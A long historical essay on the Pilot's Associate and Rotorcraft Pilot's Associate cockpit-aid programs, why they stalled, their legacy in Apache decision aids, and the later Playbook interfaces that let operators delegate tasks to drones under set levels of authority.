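The two programs stopped at different stages, and there is much better evidence about why for the PA than for the RPA. The Air Force officers who ran the PA wrote in 1991 that parts of its design needed technology that did not yet exist. The RPA flew, and in 2000 its Army manager described a plan to install it in production Apaches. The Army did not carry out that plan, and nobody involved seems to have published the reason. Other explanations, such as pilots' distrust or the cancellation of the Comanche helicopter, have some support but are mostly inferred from what else was happening at the time.

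### Technology that the Pilot's Associate needed

According to the Good Science Project, Lockheed's 1988 demonstration pleased the Air Force so much that it hoped to have a system ready to help fly missions within three years. By about 1991 it was clear that the PA would not get that far. Sheila Banks was the Air Force laboratory's chief engineer on the PA and Carl Lizza was its program manager, so their paper from that year is the most direct testimony about what went wrong. Banks and Lizza named four areas where research had not caught up with the design:

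- reasoning under uncertainty
- modeling the pilot
- tools for developing the software
- verifying and validating knowledge-based systems, which means checking that they meet their specification and that they do what their users need

The engineers' own work provides evidence of two weaknesses in the Pilot's Associate (PA). Much of what a fighter pilot knows about an enemy is uncertain, but the PA's rules for recognizing plans either applied or did not, and could not represent degrees of uncertainty. Its model of the pilot was also limited. In the mission that Rouse and Hammer replayed, the PA sometimes swapped two displays on the left-hand screen. Pilots objected to the flash of movement, but the engineers had never treated moving a display as a decision that needed reasons.

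Rouse and Hammer could not trace every fault they wanted to because tracing errors by hand was too slow. They wrote that the notations for describing a knowledge base were inadequate or did not exist. They wanted an editor that would draw the plan-goal graph, check each new plan against design rules and show plans switching on and off as a recorded mission ran. Programmers of ordinary software already had debuggers with similar functions.

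According to the Good Science Project, the PA also could not recognize certain maneuvers or accurately predict the geometry that would result from them. By a rough calculation, if an enemy fighter at 500 knots began a level 5 g turn and the computer assumed it would fly straight on, the predicted position would be wrong by about 2.2 kilometers after ten seconds. With an error that large, advice about when to shoot or which way to turn could be worse than no advice.

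Rouse and Hammer traced the PA's unhelpful side views of missile attacks to a similar weakness. The program that chose the view ignored the angles involved. This weakness probably mattered less in the RPA, because its main targets and threats were on the ground and its crews followed set procedures.

Computing power was a problem for only a few years. The PA ran several times too slowly in its early demonstrations, and no computer that would fit in a fighter could have done better. But by 1993, according to the Good Science Project, the managers of Strategic Computing believed that small computers could run such a system in real time with capacity to spare. The RPA's flights in 1998 and 1999 support that view, at least for a helicopter. Slow computers therefore help explain why the PA was not ready in 1991, but not why the Air Force didn't return to it later.

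Banks and Lizza wrote that the PA had exposed these gaps by placing demands on the technology base, as DARPA had intended, and they did not present the gaps as a failure. The gaps left the Air Force without a finished product to install, but DARPA, the other sponsor, could be satisfied without one.

### Why checking the rules was not enough

For an aircraft, the most serious gap was verification. Someone has to decide that software is safe before an air force gives it to every squadron, and there was no accepted method for verifying a large collection of rules.

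Engineers could check whether the rules were consistent. Rouse and Hammer listed the faults these checks could find: rules that duplicate or contradict each other, circular chains of rules, conclusions that no rule can reach, and values that the program does not allow. A computer can look for all of these automatically because it needs only the rules.

A rule base can pass all these checks and still be dangerously incomplete. Suppose it has rules for a normal landing, a low-thrust landing and a gear-up landing. No two rules conflict, and the program can reach each conclusion. If the engineers forgot that a pilot can also land by catching a wire with a hook, the checker will not detect the omission, because it examines only the existing rules and does not compare them with the ways an aircraft can land.

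Trying every possible input does not solve the problem either. A program with just 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion combinations, and testing them at one per second would take 34 years. Even then, the test would cover only the 30 conditions the engineers had thought to include.

Rouse and Hammer therefore wanted engineers to compare the rules with something outside them. Flight tests are the obvious way to do this, and Rouse and Hammer considered them essential for credibility. But flight tests are expensive and can be a dangerous way to discover faults. Test planners are also unlikely to include a situation that the designers never imagined. As Rouse and Hammer put it, "it is difficult to know what you do not know." An independent test team would help, but it would overlook some situations too.

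Rouse and Hammer suggested testing one part of the system at a time against the relevant part of reality, much as engineers run a new engine on a test stand before putting it in an airplane. Their replay with the retired pilot was a small test of this kind, and they expected some testing would have to continue throughout a system's service life. They also hoped software would eventually detect its own errors in flight, but did not think this was feasible in 1990.

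Since nobody could guarantee that the software was free of modeling errors, Rouse and Hammer suggested that an authority could instead certify that it had gone through a particular process of design and evaluation. This is practical because inspectors can check whether developers did the required tests. But it gives a weaker assurance than a pilot might expect, since people can look hard for faults without knowing how many they missed. Rouse and Hammer were still finding new problems when their own replay ended.

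The amount of assurance software needs depends on what it does. Rouse and Hammer distinguished between aiding, where a bad model produces wrong advice that a pilot may follow, and automation, where it produces wrong control. A pilot may reject a poor route but is much less likely to stop the computer from releasing decoys too early. An air force could reasonably have approved the PA to make suggestions before approving it to act, although pilots would then have lost some of the help they needed when they were busiest.

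It is less clear that certification stopped either program. Banks and Lizza wrote that verification was "quickly becoming a program issue", which describes an approaching problem rather than a refusal by an airworthiness authority. The Army let the RPA fly, but a prototype flown by test pilots on a limited flight plan has to meet a lower standard than equipment for a whole fleet.

### Pilots' reluctance and late integration

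Miller and Dorneich gave more weight to people and organizations, writing in 2006 that most associate programs had "wrestled with conservative, mistrusting and risk-adverse pilots". An associate takes over some of the pilot's control in dangerous conditions, when a trained pilot is least willing to give it up.

This reluctance was one reason both systems had permissions, overrides and off switches, but the evidence that it kept them out of service is weak. All eight pilots in the RPA simulation left its display functions on, and David S., Lockheed's technical lead, recalled that Air Force pilots praised the PA's final demonstration. Neither group represents pilots in general. The RPA's pilots had about 25 hours of training, and David S. was recalling the highlight of his career more than twenty years later. Still, if pilots' opposition had ended either program, some sign of it would probably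 appear in these accounts.

Reluctance to let an associate act without the pilot's approval could also have hindered adoption indirectly. Each approval adds to the pilot's work, so a service might have decided that the remaining benefit did not justify the cost of installing an associate. Miller and Dorneich did not make this argument, and nobody seems to have measured the tradeoff.

Their other main lesson was that companies should develop and test an associate's parts together from the start, instead of joining them at the end. They also estimated that user interface design typically took 5 percent or less of the total effort, although a fault anywhere in the system reaches the pilot through the interface.

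McDonnell's first demonstration of the PA, two years into the main contract, had fully integrated software for only one of six mission segments. The program's place within DARPA also made coordination harder. According to the Good Science Project, the PA's managers relied on other DARPA managers for better computers and speech recognition but had no authority over their priorities. DARPA paid Texas Instruments to collect useful results from five research groups and fit them into later versions of the PA.

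The evidence is more circumstantial for the RPA. Late integration could explain the missing task allocation and the delayed first flight, but both could have had other causes. Miller and Dorneich also described their lessons as personal opinions about how to build associates well, not as the reason the Air Force and the Army bought neither system.

### Strategic Computing and the fighter competition

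The end of DARPA's Strategic Computing initiative does not explain the PA's fate very well, although the PA began as one of the initiative's three showpiece applications. The initiative lasted until 1993, but the Good Science Project says the PA's fate became clear around 1991 and blames technology that did not work as hoped. Tighter budgets may have made the remaining problems harder to fix, but this is an inference from the timing.

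Another project that DARPA funded under the same initiative also produced a working military system. DARPA and the Navy built expert systems to help the Pacific Fleet's staff plan operations. In 1985 engineers installed the computers near the fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and gave them the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers tried the programs and told the engineers what to change. By 1987 the system could finish some tasks in as little as 90 minutes instead of fifteen hours, and its first expert system soon went into operation monitoring ships.

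The Navy's planners, unlike the PA's pilots, could wait for an answer and check it before anyone acted, so their software could save time even if it was slow and sometimes wrong. Its developers could also test it on real data every day without endangering anyone, while the PA's developers could not test an unfinished associate in real air combat. This suggests that the difficulty lay more in the fighter pilot's job than in expert systems as such.

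The contractors also had a reason to lose interest once the Advanced Tactical Fighter competition was decided. Lockheed and McDonnell had shared the PA's costs to improve their chances of winning it. In April 1991 the Air Force chose the design from Lockheed's team, which became the F-22. McDonnell Douglas was a partner in the losing team.

After that, neither company could use the PA to help win the contract. McDonnell no longer had a new Air Force fighter to put it in. Lockheed did, but it now had to deliver an aircraft on schedule, and adding software that nobody knew how to verify would have increased the risk. The competition is therefore a plausible reason for the companies to have stopped spending their own money while the hardest work remained. But no participant's account confirms this, and the Air Force had still been planning a piloted, real-time test for the next phase.

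### The Army's plan for the Apache

The RPA's contract was for an advanced technology demonstration, which is supposed to show that an idea works well enough for someone else to develop and buy it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2001), which covers aviation research, successful technology moves to separate programs for engineering development or to the offices in charge of particular aircraft. The RPA could therefore meet all its goals and still go no further if no aircraft office paid for the next step.

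The Army's Apache program office intended for a while to put the RPA into service. In 2000 Lieutenant Colonel George Dimitrov, then the Army's RPA manager, told Flight International that the office had embraced the system. Lopez reported that the Army wanted to install it, starting in 2007, in 218 older Apaches that it would rebuild to the Longbow standard. The Army had not decided whether to add the RPA to the 232 helicopters in its first Longbow contract or the 298 in the next. It was also considering the system for a command version of the Black Hawk helicopter.

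The plan was to start installation eight years after the flight tests, using new processors that the rebuilt helicopters were due to receive. Lopez gave no budget for it. The plan therefore depended on a third contract, another upgrade and continued support from an office whose managers would change several times before 2007.

Meanwhile, the Army's research funding for cockpit decision aids had become much smaller, and its main purpose had changed. The RPA had cost $80 million over six years, or about $13 million a year. The 2001 budget shows $2.0 million in fiscal year 2000 for the project that included cockpit decision aids, an estimated $3.6 million in 2001 and $8.1 million planned for 2002. Most of the listed work concerned helicopter crews operating with uncrewed aircraft, and the decision aids were to become part of that work. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for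 shift to UCAV program* reported that the Army and Boeing were also passing the RPA's results to an uncrewed combat aircraft. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003) lists, among Congress's additions, another $1.6 million for data links to uncrewed aircraft.

These documents cover research, so they would not list any production money the Apache office had set aside. They show that the Army's researchers had moved on, but they can't prove that the production plan was never funded.

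StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (November 2004) described the Army as ready to install the RPA's hardware and software in its Apaches, suggesting that the plan from 2000 was still active. It gave no contract, number of helicopters or date. But The War Zone's *Here's The Army's Plan For Making Its Apaches More Capable At Sea* (2018) identified a future upgrade called Version 6 as the first Apache that would have a Cognitive Decision Aiding System. If that is right, neither the plan from 2000 nor the installation that StrategyPage expected was carried out.

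### The cancellation of the Comanche

The RAH-66 Comanche was a scout and attack helicopter that Boeing and Sikorsky were developing for the Army. When Boeing showed the RPA to the press in 1999, it named the Comanche and the Joint Strike Fighter as aircraft that might carry it. In 2000, Dimitrov said the RPA was "still being looked at" for the Comanche, and Boeing had begun early design work to fit it into the helicopter.

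The Army canceled the Comanche helicopter in February 2004, which removed one aircraft that might have carried the RPA. A new helicopter can suit an associate better than an old one, because its designers can plan the displays, computers and software together. But the Army had not committed to putting the RPA in the Comanche. Its 2001 research budget provided only for a study of whether the technology for working with uncrewed aircraft could be transferred to that helicopter.

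The cancellation also does not explain what happened to the plan for the Apache. As Defense Industry Daily's *AH-64E Apache Block III* notes, the collapse of the Comanche program helped keep the Apache as the Army's main armed helicopter for several more decades. If anything, this gave the Army a stronger reason to improve the Apache's cockpit. The evidence supports only that the RPA lost one uncertain route into service in 2004 and that its other route had no visible funding.

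### Did parts of the associates survive in crewed aircraft?

The boldest claim that associate technology survived concerns the F-22. Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that associate technologies "are being incorporated into the F-22 Raptor", citing a 2004 web page by ISX Corporation, a contractor that had worked on the PA. ISX was in a position to know, but it had a commercial reason to link its work to the Air Force's newest fighter.

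The claim is also too vague to test. "Technologies" could mean working software, a method such as the plan-goal graph, or general lessons about combining information. The F-22 does merge data from several sensors into one picture for the pilot, which was among the PA's aims, but engineers could have developed that without the PA. David S., who worked at Lockheed's plant in Marietta, Georgia, until 1997, wrote that the PA team had "changed the face of combat" but did not mention the F-22. The claim may be true of some ideas or code, but it is not good evidence that the F-22 has an associate that infers what its pilot is trying to do.

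Miller and Dorneich had firmer grounds for describing transfers outside aviation, since Miller had worked on several of them at Honeywell. They reported that lessons from the associate programs, and in some cases code and algorithms, were used in aids for running oil refineries and caring for elderly people at home.

The case that this technology survived in a cockpit is stronger for the Apache. In July 2014 its program office asked companies what they could offer as a "Cognitive Decision Aiding System", the name the RPA's engineers had used for their associate layer. The U.S. Army's *Cognitive Decision Aiding System (CDAS)* (2014) was a request for information, not an offer to buy. Aviation Week noted that it came 15 years after the RPA's flight tests.

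Many of the functions on the Army's list would have been familiar to the RPA's designers:

| Function | RPA | The Army's 2014 request |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a new route around an unexpected threat | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend a firing position | Yes | Yes |
| Divide targets among several helicopters | Yes | Yes |
| Send reports automatically | In the design for task allocation | Yes, when the crew selected it |
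| Infer the crew's current task | Yes, for one task in the 1998 simulation | Not on the list |
| Choose display pages to suit the task | Yes | Not on the list |

The request also included aids that respond to a specific danger. One would tell a crew that had accidentally flown into cloud to turn or climb away from terrain, and give them a route to the nearest suitable airfield. Another would display a warning and inhibit a weapon when friendly forces were inside the weapon's danger area. An engineer can specify and test these functions one at a time. Inferring a crew's intentions and rearranging the cockpit to match are much harder to test this way, which may be why the Army left them out, though the request gives no reasons.

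In its request, the Army asked for "existing, proven technology solutions" and required companies to name two customers for whom they had installed similar systems within the past three years. Boeing's 1999 prototype alone could not have met that condition. The request did not mention the RPA, so the shared name and functions make a connection likely but do not show that any of the old software remained.

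Version 6 of the AH-64E Apache did include a Cognitive Decision Aiding System. DOT&E's *FY19 Army Programs*, a report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes it as a way to improve pilots' situational awareness. Tests in 2018 had found faults in other parts of the upgrade, including the mission processor and the radar, so the Army postponed the main operational test until 2019. Crews then flew realistic combat scenarios in Version 6 and the older Version 4.

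Pilots found Version 6 easier to use and reported a lower workload. Units with Version 6 also detected and engaged enemy radars at 4.5 times the rate of units with Version 4. Version 6 had better sensors as well as the decision aid, and DOT&E credited the sensors for this improvement. It gave no separate result for the decision aid.

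## From inferring intent to taking instructions for uncrewed vehicles

While the Army's plan to put the RPA into crewed Apaches stalled, researchers applied parts of the associate programs to uncrewed aircraft. Army and industry engineers used the RPA's decision aids in tests where helicopter crews controlled a drone. Separately, Christopher Miller, who had worked on the RPA's Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) at Honeywell, helped develop an interface that kept the associates' task models and planners. Operators stated the task themselves, so the computer no longer had to infer it from their behavior.

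### Helicopter crews and the Hunter drone

Aviation Week reported a transfer from the RPA to Boeing's Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle, an uncrewed attack jet. The report shows what the Army and Boeing intended, but not which parts of the RPA the engineers eventually used. A route planner would have suited the jet, while software that arranged a crew's screens could have helped only the operators on the ground.

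The evidence is much better for the Hunter, a fixed-wing reconnaissance drone that the Army normally flew from a ground station. *Hunter standoff killer team (HSKT) ground and flight test results* (Moreland, Ennis and colleagues, 2007) describes a project called AMUST-Baseline that gave an Apache's copilot "Level IV" control of a Hunter, meaning the copilot could fly the drone, operate its sensors and receive its data directly. Lopez reported what appears to be the same demonstration in about 2000, and added that the engineers had linked the drone's targets to the helicopter's own sensors.

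The copilot now had a second aircraft to manage as well as the Apache's weapons and sensors. The next project, AMUST-D, therefore used the RPA's decision aids to help with both jobs. Its engineers produced the Warfighter's Associate for the Apache and the Mobile Commander's Associate for a Black Hawk that served as a flying command post. A data link connected both helicopters to the Hunter.

The Army planned to test these systems in a larger demonstration called the Hunter Standoff Killer Team. In the proposal Lopez described, an airborne commander would use a Hunter or a radar aircraft to find moving targets, then order an attack by Apaches or a Navy F/A-18. The F/A-18 would drop a glide bomb that could receive new target positions as it fell. Keith Arthur, the Army researcher who had helped evaluate the RPA, said this would turn the pilot's associate "into a commander's associate". The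 work was to take four years from fiscal year 2001 and end with a trial by military users in South Korea.

It took longer, partly because of the Iraq war. According to FlightGlobal, the Army had sent its Hunters and most of its Apaches to Iraq, so the team had no drone to test with. The Army considered using the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, instead. The team's targeting pod also had a software compatibility problem.

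The first joint tests in 2005 took place with the aircraft on ramps and taxiways, so they tested the exchange of messages but not the mission. *Hunter Standoff Killer Team ACTD Success*, an account by NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, describes two events at a naval air station in Maryland. In April, the command Black Hawk sent target data to an F/A-18 and an Air Force F-15E over Link 16, a secure military data link. The team repeated the test in August without the F-15E.

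The main demonstration took place in April 2006 at Fort Hood, Texas. SpaceWar's *NGC-Led Joint Industry-U.S. Army Team Receives Award For Hunter UAS Demonstration* (2006) gives the account of Northrop Grumman, which built the Hunter drone. The drone took off before the helicopters and sent pictures to the Black Hawk. The crew of one Apache controlled the drone, which tracked the targets and marked them with a laser. A second Apache fired four Hellfire missiles, and all four hit. Northrop Grumman called this the first tactical use of a complete team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft by operational personnel outside a test environment.

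The live fire showed that a helicopter crew could use a drone to mark targets for another helicopter. It provides little evidence about the associate software, because a Hellfire can hit a laser-marked target whether or not a decision aid helped the crew find it. Moreland and colleagues wrote that the decision aids and the drone together gave pilots and commanders a better picture of threats and targets, but they described better survival and effectiveness only as potential benefits.

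The descent from the RPA is well documented, however. Moreland and colleagues say the decision aids came from it, and Miller and Dorneich describe a "direct lineage" from the RPA to both new associates and the Hunter team. They also expected the work to reach the crew stations of Future Combat Systems, the Army's planned family of new ground vehicles and drones.

### Tasking interfaces and Playbook

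Controlling one drone from an Apache was already demanding, but military planners wanted one person to control several. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that drones over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people each. DARPA wanted to reverse that ratio. Nobody could fly five aircraft at once with joysticks, but the agency's Mixed Initiative Control of Automata program aimed to let one person control at least five uncrewed combat aircraft in a realistic simulation.

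Miller, Pelican and Goldman (1999), in *A High-Level "Tasking" Interface for Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, had already proposed that the operator assign tasks to such aircraft. In the same year, Miller and Goldman also published their theory of how a computer could infer a person's plan from observed actions, so they were working on both better intent inference and an alternative to it.

The alternative became Playbook, which Honeywell first paid for and DARPA later supported. Its name comes from team sports. A quarterback calls a play that the other players have all learned, rather than controlling their every step. The play's name specifies a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it, and the players work out the rest on the field.

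A computer can do this only if its definition of each play matches the operator's. Playbook therefore has a task model that divides large tasks into smaller ones. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a ground attack must include a flight in, the attack and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defenses with artillery support, a decoy or an additional attack. The RPA's Task Network had also divided missions into tasks, but it represented what the crew was doing. Playbook's model describes what the uncrewed aircraft can do, because the operator uses it to give them orders.

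The planner then fills in whatever the operator left open. It works down the task model, choosing a method for each task and checking limits such as fuel and deadlines, until it reaches actions that the aircraft's control software can handle. A separate program makes small adjustments during the flight.

The planner also checks the operator's choices. If a target is too far away for the available fuel, it reports that no plan will work. It can also gray out menu options that earlier choices have ruled out, so the operator does not spend time on a plan that will fail.

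Miller and colleagues' prototype was for planning on the ground before a mission. To stop an enemy from using an airfield, the operator selected "airfield denial", then marked the target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planner could do the rest, so a plan for several aircraft might take as few as five selections. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, could also choose the aircraft, their formation and the points on their route.

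Adding detail to a plan was useful only up to a point. Miller and colleagues gave the example of a plan that set an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at a time specified to the hundredth of a second, although nobody can know whether that setting will be right until a fraction of a second beforehand. They therefore wanted operators to leave such decisions to the machine, as a commander leaves them to a pilot.

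Playbook kept the associates' shared task model, automatic planning and criticism of plans, but it did not infer new goals from the operator's behavior and act on them unasked. The operator started each new task with an instruction, although the computer still made many decisions about how to carry it out.

Experience with the RPA probably influenced this change. The software sometimes activated the wrong task, and pilots liked the buttons that let them correct it. If pilots can tell the computer which task they are doing after it makes a mistake, they can also tell it at the start. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich looked back on the associate programs and advised designers to "beware relying too heavily on inferred operator state or intent."

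### Goals, limits and authority

An operator may want to specify a result, a method or only something to avoid. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, listed five types of instruction that an interface should allow:

- A goal, such as making an airfield unusable.
- A plan, which is a series of actions to carry out.
- A prohibition, such as not flying through a particular valley.
- A stipulation, which is something the plan must include, such as a meeting point.
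- A policy, which gives values to different outcomes so that the computer can choose between them.

The early prototypes accepted only plans and stipulations. Miller suggested using the plan-goal graph from the Pilot's Associate (PA) to let operators state goals as well. The PA had searched the graph upward, from an action to a goal that could explain it. In Playbook, the operator could choose a goal at the top, and the planner could search downward for a way to reach it.

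Policies are useful when a commander can't foresee every case. Miller and several colleagues had built a separate program that used them to allocate radio capacity on a battlefield. A commander might assign an importance of 0.2 to ordinary requests for weather information and 0.8 to requests from a reconnaissance mission for one particular unit. The network could then prioritize messages without the commander having to review each one.

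None of these instructions specifies whether the computer may act alone. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the Air Force Research Laboratory, added a scale of authority:

| Authority | What the computer may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Act without reporting |
| Inform | Act and report what it has done |
| Override | Act unless the person steps in |
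| Approval | Prepare a plan but wait for permission to carry it out |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan, after which the person decides who will carry it out |
| Monitor | Comment on the person's own plan |
| None | Nothing |

The operator can give the computer different levels of authority for different parts of a task. For the task "overfly target", the operator might require approval for the choice of aircraft, give full authority for the flight to the target and ask only for recommendations about the photographs. The operator would also decide which aircraft and other resources the computer could use. Earlier versions of Playbook had mostly held authority constant, with the computer making a plan and submitting it for approval either before starting or while carrying it out.

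### Two ways to watch a road

An invented example, with invented numbers, shows how these instructions differ from an associate's inferences. A helicopter crew needs to watch 24 kilometers of road between a bridge and a junction. The crew has two drones, A, which is watching a village, and B, which is waiting nearby.

An associate like the RPA would begin with the crew's behavior. For example, the copilot centers the map on a road, points the helicopter's sensor at the bridge and opens a message about an enemy convoy. The software compares these actions with its templates and infers that the crew wants to watch the road. If the crew authorized this kind of response before takeoff, the software sends one drone to each half of the road and shows the drones' video on the copilot's screens, without any instruction from the copilot.

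But the same actions could also mean that the copilot wants to use the bridge as a landmark on the way home and opened the message only to clear it. In that case, the associate has taken drone A away from the village for no reason. The crew can correct the inferred task with a button, but the drone still has to fly back, and nobody is watching the village in the meantime.

With Playbook, the copilot calls a play named "monitor road", marks the bridge and the junction on the map and assigns both drones. This is enough for the planner to start. The copilot has time to add some conditions:

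| Instruction | Type |
|---|---|
| Look at every part of the road at least once every 10 minutes | Stipulation |
| Do not cross the river | Prohibition |
| If there is a conflict, watching the bridge matters most | Policy |
| Ask before leaving the road to follow a vehicle | Approval |

The planner gives each drone 12 kilometers of road to fly up and down. Suppose that each drone flies at 120 kilometers an hour, or 2 kilometers a minute, and sees only the road directly below it. The longest gap between two looks occurs at the ends of each stretch, because the drone has to fly to the other end and back:

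*T = 2L / v = (2 × 12) / 2 = 12 minutes*

where *L* is the length of the stretch and *v* is the drone's speed. This breaks the copilot's 10-minute rule. The planner reports the problem and offers some solutions. The drones could fly at 144 kilometers an hour, or they could watch only 20 kilometers of road. The copilot might instead accept a 12-minute gap, knowing that the convoy will take at least 15 minutes to pass.

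The copilot now knows where both drones are going and why. The planner can also warn that drone A already has a job at the village, in case the copilot has forgotten. But if the copilot had been too busy to think of the road, nobody would have called the play, whereas the associate might have detected the need and started the surveillance.

### Adaptable and adaptive automation

The associates used adaptive automation, in which the computer decides when to change the displays or take over a task, whereas Playbook is adaptable automation, which leaves those decisions to the person. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman argued that adaptable automation could give people a better grasp of the situation, a more balanced workload and better overall performance. Parasuraman's 1992 review had found no reliable evidence that adaptive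 automation kept pilots involved.

The simplest argument for adaptable automation is that people usually know what they want to do. A computer that tries to infer this from button presses may get it wrong. If the pilot states the task, the computer will work on the right one, though it can still make a bad plan.

Giving instructions may also help the operator keep track of the work. Miller and colleagues expected most of the benefits of delegation to come from keeping the operator involved in creating, reviewing and monitoring the plan. For example, a pilot who has sent a drone to a road should be less surprised to find it there than one whose computer sent it automatically.

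An instruction can also help the computer decide when to interrupt. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, used the example of an anesthesiologist who supervises several colleagues. The supervisor reviews their plans at the start and gets occasional updates, but wants to be interrupted immediately if something important departs from the plan. In the road example, the drones would not need to report each turn at the junction, but should report that bad weather has hidden the bridge.

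Miller and Dorneich added a legal argument, writing that the laws of war require a human to make the final decision to use force. A computer that chooses which information to show could weaken the person's control over that decision even if it never fires a weapon. But a called play does not remove this problem completely, because a planner also chooses which options to present.

These arguments came before much of the evidence. In 2002 Miller and colleagues had not yet built a simulation realistic enough to test Playbook with people, and *Delegation Architectures* still described the work as a proof of concept. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) later reported a simulator experiment in which six pairs of video-game players sharing a group of drones performed best overall when they could call plays.

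Johnson (2025) cites laboratory work by Kaber and Endsley (2004) on tasks that required continuous control. Intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance and supported awareness, compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. This suggests that people can benefit when a computer changes how much it helps, but it does not show that adaptive automation is better than adaptable automation.

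### The cost of giving instructions

The disadvantage of adaptable automation is that someone has to instruct it. Miller wrote in 2014 that calling a play is extremely fast, but adding detail takes more time and effort, and reviewing the resulting plan takes more still. *Delegation Architectures* also warned that a poor subordinate can create more work than it saves.

A short instruction leaves more decisions to the machine. Miller and colleagues gave the example of a pilot who tells an uncrewed aircraft to "reconnoiter" an area. The pilot can give this instruction quickly, but the aircraft may then choose any route and speed. A pilot who wants it to stay out of sight has to specify that as well.

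People can give each other short instructions partly because they share much common sense. Miller pointed out that a football captain never has to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players. Programmers have to build this kind of knowledge into a machine. Some of it is already built in, such as routines that automatically bring a drone back if it loses its radio link. Miller thought a planner should also warn the pilot before starting a play that would leave an aircraft short of fuel. But no list of such rules will cover everything, so even a correctly understood instruction can have unexpected results.

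Giving instructions is also hardest when the crew most needs help. In Miller's example, a helicopter comes under small-arms fire. An associate that recognizes the pilot's reaction can bring up the right displays immediately, but a pilot using a playbook has to stop and call a play or do without the help.

A simple calculation shows when inference saves time. **The times are invented.** Suppose that calling a play takes 15 seconds. If the computer acts on a wrong inference, the pilot needs 60 seconds to notice, undo the action and call the right play. If the computer is wrong with probability *p*, its automatic actions cost the pilot an average of 60*p* seconds. Inference is therefore faster only if

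*60p < 15*, or *p < 0.25*

The computer can be wrong almost a quarter of the time and still save the pilot some work, but this estimate counts only the pilot's time. If drone A leaves the village because of a wrong inference, the crew may miss something important there, and a small average saving in time would not make up for that.

### Combining inference and instructions

A computer could use its inference to suggest a play and leave the decision to the pilot. Suppose that reading and answering a suggestion takes 3 seconds and that the computer is wrong 30 percent of the time. The three methods then have these average costs when the pilot wants something done:

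| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| The pilot calls the play | 15 seconds |
| The computer acts on its inference | 0.3 × 60 = 18 seconds |
| The computer suggests a play | 3 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.5 seconds |

Suggestions are fastest here because a wrong one is easy to reject. But the computer may also make suggestions when the pilot wants nothing done, and each would take another 3 seconds of attention. A system that suggested a new play every minute would soon become a nuisance. Miller and Dorneich called Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that offered unrequested help with documents, "infamous" and considered it the most widely deployed associate-like system of its time.

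Miller's scale of authority makes this kind of combination easier to specify. The crew could give the computer full authority to adjust a drone's route along the road, but require approval before it starts a new surveillance task. Before takeoff, they could also authorize an automatic response to emergencies such as incoming fire, when waiting for approval would be more dangerous than a mistaken response.

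The computer would still have to infer some intent even at the "monitor" level. If the pilot starts work without stating a plan, the computer must recognize the plan before it can criticize it. But a wrong inference at this level produces only a bad comment. Instructions should also make later inferences easier. Once the copilot has called "monitor road", a turn toward the bridge has an obvious explanation, and the computer can look for signs that the plan has changed instead of considering every possible goal.

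*Designing by Degree* describes three ways for people to direct an uncrewed naval vessel: delegating tasks throughout, delegating goals throughout, or using different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. Experts thought the third best fitted operations, regulations and the available technology. This supports varying the machine's authority, but the experts did not compare crews who stated their intentions with crews whose computers inferred them.

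### Tasking uncrewed aircraft in 2025 and 2026

US Army crews have worked with drones in combat for about 20 years. *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) describes how an aviation brigade in Iraq paired an Apache battalion with a drone task force in 2006 to find roadside bombs and important targets. An officer who was there thought it was "the future of warfare". Progress since then has been disappointing, as the essay's title suggests.

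The Army has begun launching small drones from the helicopter itself. *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort* (Daniels, 2026) reports that an AH-64E Apache released an A700 drone on February 26, 2026. Daniels, who managed Apache development for the Army, writes that the team went from a requirement to a demonstration in less than six months, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The Army wants such drones to scout ahead of the helicopter and extend the reach of its weapons and electronic warfare.

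Daniels did not explain how the drone received its task. It might have followed a route engineers loaded before takeoff, or the crew might have directed it in flight. If the crew had to control it constantly, that would bring back the workload problem the Warfighter's Associate was meant to ease. Daniels also did not mention the RPA or its successors, so the documented link between the RPA and the Army's drone teams extends to the Hunter tests but not to the 2026 launch.

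Pilots can also delegate the flying of their own aircraft, which Miller and colleagues were studying by 2002. DARPA (2018) described a test in which an Army pilot supervised an automated S-76B helicopter through a tablet and special controls. The pilot had first used the tablet only three days earlier but could change the route during the flight. The pilot was clearly giving instructions to automation, but the test involved no other aircraft, and DARPA did not connect it with Playbook or the associate programs.

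The clearest link to current research is Dudek and Schulte's work at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich on how pilots should direct drones from a cockpit. In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, they write that in most approaches the pilot delegates tasks to the drones and monitors the results, and they cite a 2005 paper by Miller and several colleagues as an example. They still consider the exact form of this interaction an open question, partly because the situation in air combat can change within minutes, so an instruction that was sensible when the pilot gave it may soon be out of date.

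Miller and Dorneich listed the German cockpit assistants by Schulte and Reiner Onken among the projects that the associate programs had influenced or that shared their goals. Schulte later helped develop the 2024 system for recognizing helicopter crews' plans. The Munich researchers have therefore continued to work on both inferring pilots' intentions and letting pilots delegate.

The US Army is also still studying adaptive automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report from the Army's aeromedical laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) examine how handoffs between pilot and computer affect workload, awareness and trust. They also consider transparency (how well the pilot can see what the automation is doing and why), which is much the same concern that the PA's designers had.
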